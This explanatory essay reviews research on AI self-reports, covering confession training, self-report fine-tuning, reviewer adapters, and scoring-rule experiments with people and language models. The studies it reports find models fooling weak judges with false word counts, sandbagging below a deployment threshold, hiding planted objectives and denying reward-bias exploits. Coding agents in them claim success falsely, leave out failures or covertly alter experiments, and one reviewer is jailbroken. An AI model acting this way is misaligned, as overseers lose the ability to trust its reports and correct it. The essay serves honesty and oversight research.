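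Explicit instructions are the easiest to check because the judge can find them in the user's request. Identifying implicit ones, such as not tampering with a test, depends on what the judge expects. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss "unknown-unknowns" because of their rigid structure, and that a model might be honest only about the questions that developers know to ask.

The third part of the confession gives a model another way to avoid a clear admission: it can mark every objective as satisfied and mention the problem under "uncertainties". A reader who looks only at the verdicts will miss the problem, so Barak and colleagues count such cases separately from full admissions.

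### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke misbehaviour such as breaking instructions, making up facts and exploiting flaws in tests. On average across these datasets, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases.

The 4.4 per cent figure for unconfessed violations is a share of all cases, including those in which the answer complied. The model therefore failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its violations if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth. The figure also leaves out false confessions, so a model that confessed every time would score zero, the best possible result. OpenAI reports that false confessions and unconfessed violations mostly came from honest confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can do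 little about mistakes the model hasn't noticed.

OpenAI also ran an experiment in which a deliberately weak model graded both answers and confessions. The task, as in the chef's letter, was to write sentences with set numbers of words. The judge was bad at counting, so the answering model learned to deceive it with false word counts. As training went on, the judge's accuracy at spotting failed answers fell, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all its failures.

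This supports the assumption that honesty is the easier way to score well, since the confession judge was just as easy to fool. Barak and colleagues also report that confessions were highly accurate when the answer had complied, so the result does not simply come from indiscriminate confessing. But the task suits the assumption unusually well, because even a judge that is bad at counting can check a single sentence once the confession points to it.

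Another possible explanation for the improvement is that the model was never inclined to lie, but confessed carelessly at first and learned to check its work more thoroughly. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could repeat the training with the same weak judge for the answers but no reward for confessions, and see whether the confessions still improve.

### More honest, or more thorough?

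The same doubt applies to the main results. OpenAI's tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about the misbehavior afterwards. If the model would have told the truth when asked even without this training, there was little dishonesty to correct.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. A judge sorted them into five groups:

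- the model said that the bad behaviour had caused it to fail an objective;
- it mentioned the behaviour without saying so;
- it said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred;
- it did not mention the behaviour;
- it denied the behaviour.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model usually denied the bad behaviour or didn't mention it, both of which were correct. When the model had behaved badly, training mainly made it name a failed objective more often instead of saying it was unsure. That makes confessions more useful, but a model would also change in this way if it became more careful or more decisive.

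In one test, the model gave full confessions less often after training. The test was for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, and in it the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. Barak and colleagues found that most of the incomplete confessions admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that the model had done so to avoid passing the threshold. A judge can check an admission of wrong answers against the answers themselves, but has little to check a stated motive against.

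A better test of honesty would be to apply the training to a model that lies in its confessions and check whether it stops lying. Researchers would also have to test whether the special format matters, for example by asking for the same report in an ordinary follow-up question.

Even if the training mainly improves thoroughness, it has the practical advantage that the judge needs no true labels, so developers can add confessions to all their training tasks instead of a few staged ones. Barak and colleagues argue that this would keep models from learning to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

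### When a denial is the easier story

Commenting on the post by Barak and colleagues, one reader objected that honest reports will stop being the easiest to give as models improve. A model may do something wrong that people would hardly notice, then report what a person would have concluded from the obvious signs. Checking a report that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original answer. Another reader added that a model imitating the judge's opinion earns the reward whenever an honest model does, and also when the judge is mistaken.

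A third reader replied that developers can vary how they check the work, so that the model has to guess what the judge will notice. How much this helps depends on how well the model guesses. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of honest admissions, the model can expect a false denial to earn more only when it is more than 95 per cent sure that the judge will accept it. A model that often guesses wrong therefore does better to confess, but one that can recognize when a denial is safe will confess except in those cases, where it will deny, as the answerer did when it knew that the junior colleague never opened the annex.

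### Training on errors that the developers planted

Developers can work around the missing label by training a model to admit faults in cases where they know the truth, and hoping that the honesty carries over to cases where they don't. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) took this approach with a method called self-report fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations and uses no scoring rule.

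Li and colleagues generated 385 factual questions at secondary-school level, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appears in two conversations, one for each answer, for a total of 770 examples. After the model answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the initial answer and the honest reply, so it learned to make mistakes as well as admit them.

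The tests were four long tasks in which the model was instructed to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one, the model had to organize a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. In another, it had to book flights only with American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what that objective was.

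Before training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. After training, it nearly always admitted having one, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1 per cent of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. The interrogator recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, up from none. When Li and colleagues also gave the model a harmless false objective to use as a cover story, the share of true details recovered stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

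These changes are much larger than those OpenAI found, partly because the untrained model lied every time, which left more room for improvement. Untrained Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40 per cent of the details, even though it was told to conceal them.

The training seems to work only if there is some dishonesty to correct. When Li and colleagues trained the model to admit mistakes they had placed in the conversation, without also training it to make mistakes, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. GPT-4.1 already answered 99 per cent of the follow-up questions correctly, so it had little to learn from the admissions alone. Learning to give false answers reduced its accuracy on these questions to 72 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent.

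The other variation used hard questions on which the model was consistently and confidently wrong. Teaching it to report the truth about its answers largely eliminated the benefit, while teaching it to report what it wrongly believed restored much of it. Here too, an honest report is one that matches belief, so developers who train a model on correct labels that it disbelieves may be teaching it to say things it considers false.

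The training also reduced how often the model followed its system instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72 to 61 per cent of cases. Since the order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, some confessions may reflect disobedience instead of honesty. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

The tests also measured whether the model admitted having been given an objective, not whether it had pursued that objective. The model completed the hidden objectives in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, so an admission doesn't establish what it did in a given run. Li and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe an objective it learned in training rather than from its instructions.

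The interrogator got better results by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details than by asking an open question, which led to more denials and refusals. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful.

### A reviewer that is switched off while the model answers

Self-report fine-tuning and OpenAI's method both change the model that does the task. In OpenAI's method, the same weights produce the answer and the confession, even though the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The reviewer is active only after the answer is finished, so it can't affect the answer, and developers can make it as suspicious as they like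 without making the model worse at the task.

The reviewer writes an assessment that ends in PASS or FAIL. To produce training examples, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to provoke misbehaviour. For example, a task might be to review an essay, with or without an instruction to avoid upsetting its author. Claude then saw the answers to both versions and wrote the assessment that the reviewer should learn to give. Claude had more evidence from the two answers than a judge would have from one, but the label was still Claude's judgement. After filtering, Dietz and colleagues had 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 kinds of misconduct.

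The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. One of these biases favoured answers that mention countries' populations in parentheses, even when they are irrelevant. Half of the test answers exploited a bias:

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
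| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B as an outsider | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter trained on the ordinary model's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter trained on the deceptive model's own answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

The outsider is the best comparison, because it shows how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone. Much of the rise from 72 to 96 per cent probably comes from information the model retains about its own training, since its reviews often named the invented biases. The adapter in the last row was trained on no examples of exploiting rewards, so it generalised from other kinds of misconduct. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts, which may make the results look better than they are.

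They also tested versions in which the adapter stayed off while the model reread its answer, so that the reviewer worked with the same internal states that had produced the answer. These versions had lower average accuracy, at 84.8 and 87.3 per cent, so the reviewer's advantage doesn't depend on preserving those states exactly.

The reviewer was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without registering that it is false, which would leave it with nothing to report. In other cases, the reviewer correctly described how it had exploited a bias, argued that this was legitimate and wrote PASS. A score based only on the final word counts such a review as a failure, although a person who read the review would learn what had happened.

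The reviewer can also be manipulated. It never wrongly wrote PASS in 30 attempts to make the main model produce harmful content, but an automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly succeeded after four attempts on average. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the reviewer's prompt protected one model against 50 further attempts but didn't help another.

Dietz and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by Wang and co-authors, who found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation can also improve its self-reports. So it is unclear how much a separate reviewer or a confession format adds beyond general honesty training.

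### Reports from models in use

OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computation and data. Neither of its two posts describes their use in a released model. OpenAI researchers have since extended the idea to software agents. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise a flag when they covertly misbehave, and found that far less misconduct went undetected.

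*Multi-step SWE* (2026) labelled 2,157 final reports by programming agents without special training in reporting, and found that agents that fail often stop early and report success. Many had seen evidence of the defect and explained it away. In one case, an agent's program passed every public test, but only 2 of those tests covered a feature that the hidden tests checked 22 times. Such an agent may sincerely believe that it has finished, so rewarding honesty would not be enough to correct its report.

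Omissions are common too. According to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), programming agents can often answer questions about failed attempts and workarounds that they left out of their routine reports. A supervisor who doesn't know about a failure has no reason to ask about it. In an Anthropic test, a research agent disclosed a covert change to an experiment only after it was questioned directly.

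Asking for a more formal report may not help. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a structured self-report that the prompt asked the model to fill in alongside its answer. The record mirrored the prose, so it added little independent evidence. Unlike a confession, it was part of the same output as the answer, and the model had not been rewarded in training for filling it in honestly.

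General questions about a model's habits are even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of how they would behave in described situations had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. A confession has an advantage because it is about a particular answer, which the model can reread.

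Admissions can be false as well. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, including a tendency to invent citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models. Some of these admissions may be true, since a model can invent citations without special training. Suppose that one model in ten has a trait and admits it 95 per cent of the time. About a third of all admissions are then true if the other models falsely admit the trait 20 per cent of the time, and about four-fifths are true if they do so 2.5 per cent of the time.

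## How people and language models respond to scoring rules

Every reward described so far works only if reporters choose the report that earns the most, or if training moves them towards it. Researchers can't check this using reports about hidden conduct, because they can't tell a misreport from an honest one. They test it instead where they know the truth, for example by telling people a probability and paying them to report it back.

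### Caution under the Brier score

Suppose the client pays 100 euros minus 100 times the Brier loss, and later learns whether the summary complied. An answerer who believes the probability of compliance is 0.7 and reports it receives 91 euros if the summary complied and 51 if it didn't, or 79 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 euros either way, and a cautious person may accept the lower average to avoid the risk.

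Let $u(x)$ be the value that the answerer places on receiving $x$ euros, and let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be the payments for compliance and violation. Setting the derivative of the expected value to zero gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u'(x_1)}{u'(x_0)}.$$

For a report above 0.5, $x_1$ is the larger payment. An extra euro is worth less to a cautious person when they already have more, so the last fraction is below 1 and the best report lies between their belief and 0.5. For someone who values money by its square root, the best report is about 0.65 if their belief is 0.7, and about 0.83 if it is 0.9. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.7 lowers the average payment by only 25 cents and narrows the gap between the two payments from 40 euros to 30.

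An imperfect check strengthens this pull. If the client sees only the junior colleague's verdict and corrects the payment for its errors, a truthful report of 0.7 earns 99 euros after a pass and 19 after a fail. The average is still 79, but the gap between the two payments has doubled, so the same cautious person now does best to report 0.59.

### Paying in chances of winning a prize

The economists Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remedy this by replacing the sum of money with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The client draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the number is larger than the Brier loss. A truthful report of 0.7 gives a 91 per cent chance of the prize if the summary complied and 51 per cent if it didn't, so the overall chance is 79 per cent.

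Only two payments are now possible, the prize or nothing. If $w$ is the overall chance of winning, the expected value to the answerer is

$$u(0) + w\,[u(\text{prize}) - u(0)].$$

Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing wants $w$ to be as large as possible, no matter how risk-averse they are, and the truthful report maximizes $w$.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized scoring rule than under the Brier score paid in money. Each participant used both rules, which could have affected the comparison. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (*Replication*, 2020) gave each participant only one rule and found the same result.

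### What people do when they see the payoffs

These experiments compare one rule with another, so they don't show whether the incentives themselves make people more truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and the researchers told participants the chance that it had chosen the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 per cent. In each of ten rounds, participants reported that chance under the lottery rule, for a prize of $8, then made further guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Since the researchers had supplied the probability, they could count any first report that differed from it as false.

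They told every participant that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned:

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how the prize draw works, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
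| Also the chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Full information about the incentive nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Of the people who saw the payoffs, 15 per cent reported the given chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who had only the assurance. The false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, and more of them fell between the truth and 50 per cent than between the truth and the nearer extreme.

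The payoffs make it tempting to report a probability closer to 50 per cent than the true one. Someone who is told that the chance of red is 80 per cent, and reports that, has a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance if it is blue. If they report 70 per cent instead, the chances are 91 and 51 per cent. That looks like a gain of 15 points for a loss of 5, but the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 per cent. With a prize of $8, this lowers the expected payment by 8 cents. Some participants wrote that they had stayed at 50 per cent because it gave them a 75 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn's colour.

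The calculator reduced misreporting, so some participants had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. Participants with the calculator still misreported more often than those who saw no figures. The researchers also measured each person's attitude to risk, which did not predict who misreported. The lottery rule removes the effect of risk attitudes, which therefore may not have been the main cause of misreporting.

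In another test, Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of lottery tickets that the rule generates, without asking about their beliefs. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20 per cent chance of counting, half chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one.

People therefore reported most accurately when they were told only that accuracy pays best. Danz and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach, because the incentive is supposed to produce truthful reports, and here people told the truth more often when they couldn't see the incentive. The assurance may also work less well when people can profit from lying. These students gained nothing from a false report, whereas someone who can earn 40 euros with a false certificate has a reason to ask how much an honest report would earn.

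They suggest asking coarser questions with larger differences in reward between good and bad answers, such as asking which outcome is more likely and offering a prize for being right. If an answerer believes one outcome has a probability of 0.7, naming the other lowers the chance of the prize from 70 to 30 per cent. Under the lottery rule, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers it only from 79 to 75 per cent. However, the coarser question gives the client less information, because the answer shows only which outcome the answerer thinks is more likely.

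### How far other experiments agree

Other work mostly supports these results. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle, though a reanalysis can't show whether new participants would behave the same way. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different payment method, in which the stated probability decides whether a person bets on the event or takes a lottery. Danz and colleagues found that revealing the incentives raised false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 per cent when the Brier score was paid in money. The effect was strongest for chances other than 50 per cent.

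The favourable results for the lottery rule don't contradict this, because the rule can do better than the Brier score and still do worse than an assurance without figures. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But in a more recent online comparison, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that methods that theoretically reward truth did not always give better data than simply asking people. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in their review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

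### Telling a language model the rule

A developer can put a scoring rule in a model's instructions, much as an experimenter explains a payment to a participant. Kalai and co-authors have proposed doing this to discourage models from guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Under their proposal, the prompt states a threshold $t$, and the model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right is above $t$.

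Each threshold tests whether the model's belief is above a cut-off, so if a model that follows the rule answers a question at a threshold of 0.5 and declines it at 0.75, its belief lies between the two.

Kalai and co-authors tried the rule on four leading models. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored less than it would have by always abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports this result and examines what following the rule would require. The model would have to treat abstaining as a possible reply, form a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold to decide whether to answer.

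Moon can't observe a model's belief, but can check whether the model's decisions are consistent with some fixed belief. As the threshold rises, a model that follows the rule should never answer more questions in total, or answer any question it declined at a lower threshold. A model can pass both checks without following the rule, for example by always abstaining.

The main tests covered four families of open models with three to eight billion parameters, each at three stages of training, which makes twelve versions. The questions asked for short facts. In one comparison, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average rates of abstention on 500 questions:

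| Instructions | No threshold | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line changed the models' behaviour far more than the threshold did. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less often as the reward for abstaining rose. For between 1 and 40 per cent of questions, depending on the version, no fixed belief could explain the set of decisions. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve versions scored between 0.48 and 0.69 points per question, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by always abstaining.

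Models that followed the instructions could produce the high rates in the second row if they had very little confidence, but these models' own signals justified more answers. The final version of OLMo 3, one of the four families, declined about 97 per cent of the questions at $t = 0.5$. When it had to answer the questions it had declined, it got 32 per cent of them right. Moon also asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the probability it gave to "true" into a calibrated estimate, and applied the threshold to that estimate outside the model. At $t = 0.5$ this method answered 46 per cent of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right.

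Moon also showed models their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct so that the models did not have to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points. So a model may apply a rule to a probability stated in the prompt but not to its own uncertainty.

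The models in Moon's tests had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems. The four models that Kalai and co-authors tested did respond to the threshold. But models can respond in the right direction without fully following the rule. Moon cites work by Kumaran and co-authors in which GPT-4o declined 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 10 per cent. In the earlier experiments on audit rules, too, models chose the report with the highest reward far more often when the prompt listed the rewards than when it only described the rule.

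### Rewarding a report in training

A scoring rule stated in the prompt works only if the model can apply it. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because it makes high-scoring reports more likely even if the formula is never in the model's input. OpenAI's confession training works this way.

Suppose a model reports either 0.6 or 0.9 on a kind of task where it complies 60 per cent of the time. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it reports 0.6, and let $R_{0.6}$ and $R_{0.9}$ be the average rewards for the two reports. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average change in the log-odds of reporting 0.6 is proportional to

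$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(R_{0.6} - R_{0.9}).$$

If the developer observes compliance and uses the Brier score, the last bracket is 0.09, so training moves the model towards 0.6. This works even if the model has no concept of probability, as long as it produces both reports often enough for the difference in reward to take effect.

The formula uses the rewards the model actually receives, even if the developer meant to give different ones. Suppose a judge can't check compliance and favours confident reports, so that reports of 0.9 receive an average reward of 0.8 and reports of 0.6 receive 0.7. The bracket is now −0.10, and the same algorithm trains the model to exaggerate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this effect in ordinary training, where a reward that favours detail and confidence over accuracy pushes models towards detailed fabrications. It also notes that language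 models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, even when these contain errors.

A model can keep a reporting habit even when the reward is correct, because learning slows as the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ shrinks. The factor is 0.25 when the model uses both reports equally often, but about 0.01 when it reports 0.9 in 99 cases out of 100, so learning starts about 25 times more slowly in the second case. If the model never reports 0.6, that report never earns a reward and training can't reinforce it.

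In work that Moon cites, Mohamadi and co-authors trained one model on several penalties for wrong answers, with the current penalty stated in the prompt, and the model responded only weakly to the stated figure. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, those models did well at high penalties, better than a threshold applied from outside the model. A model can thus adapt to the penalty it was trained on without learning to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt.

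Moon tried to teach the rule itself, using examples of correct decisions instead of rewards. After training on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at an untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1 per cent to over 93. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but adding the same sentence removed its caution too. Qwen2.5-7B did better after similar training, and at an untrained threshold of 0.75 it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

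### Misreports that the payer can't see

In all these tests, researchers could count the errors because they knew the right report. Danz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they did not know it. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which people in groups of four add numbers and then each state the chance that they came first. Among participants who saw no payoff figures, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

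A researcher with only the second set of reports would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident. Nothing in the reports would have shown that the payment had distorted them. Danz and colleagues reproduced the second result by pulling the first group's reports towards the middle, but they tried and failed to recover the first result from the second group's reports.

A client who can't observe compliance is in the same position and usually offers a weaker incentive. In the urn experiment, reporting 0.7 on a belief of 0.8 cost 8 cents. If the junior colleague's verdict replaces the outcome, the client has to shrink the corrected payments by a factor of 2.6 to turn them into chances of winning the prize, and the same lie costs about 3 cents. If the client audits 5 per cent of reports and awards the prize only after an audit, the lie costs 0.4 cents. A larger prize would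 raise these amounts, but they would remain the same small fraction of it. Under any of these payments, a report of 0.7 may reflect a belief of 0.7, or a belief of 0.8 reported cautiously. A language model may also report 0.7 because it habitually gives that figure.

The client could try to correct for such habits by comparing reports with the truth on summaries it has checked. Moon's outside threshold was calibrated on marked answers in a similar way. At a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 answers, and needed 200 to do better. It also did worse than abstaining when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to another about less familiar subjects. A client who calibrates on easily verified violations and applies the correction to hidden ones takes the same risk, and has no marked answers on the hidden ones to reveal the error.
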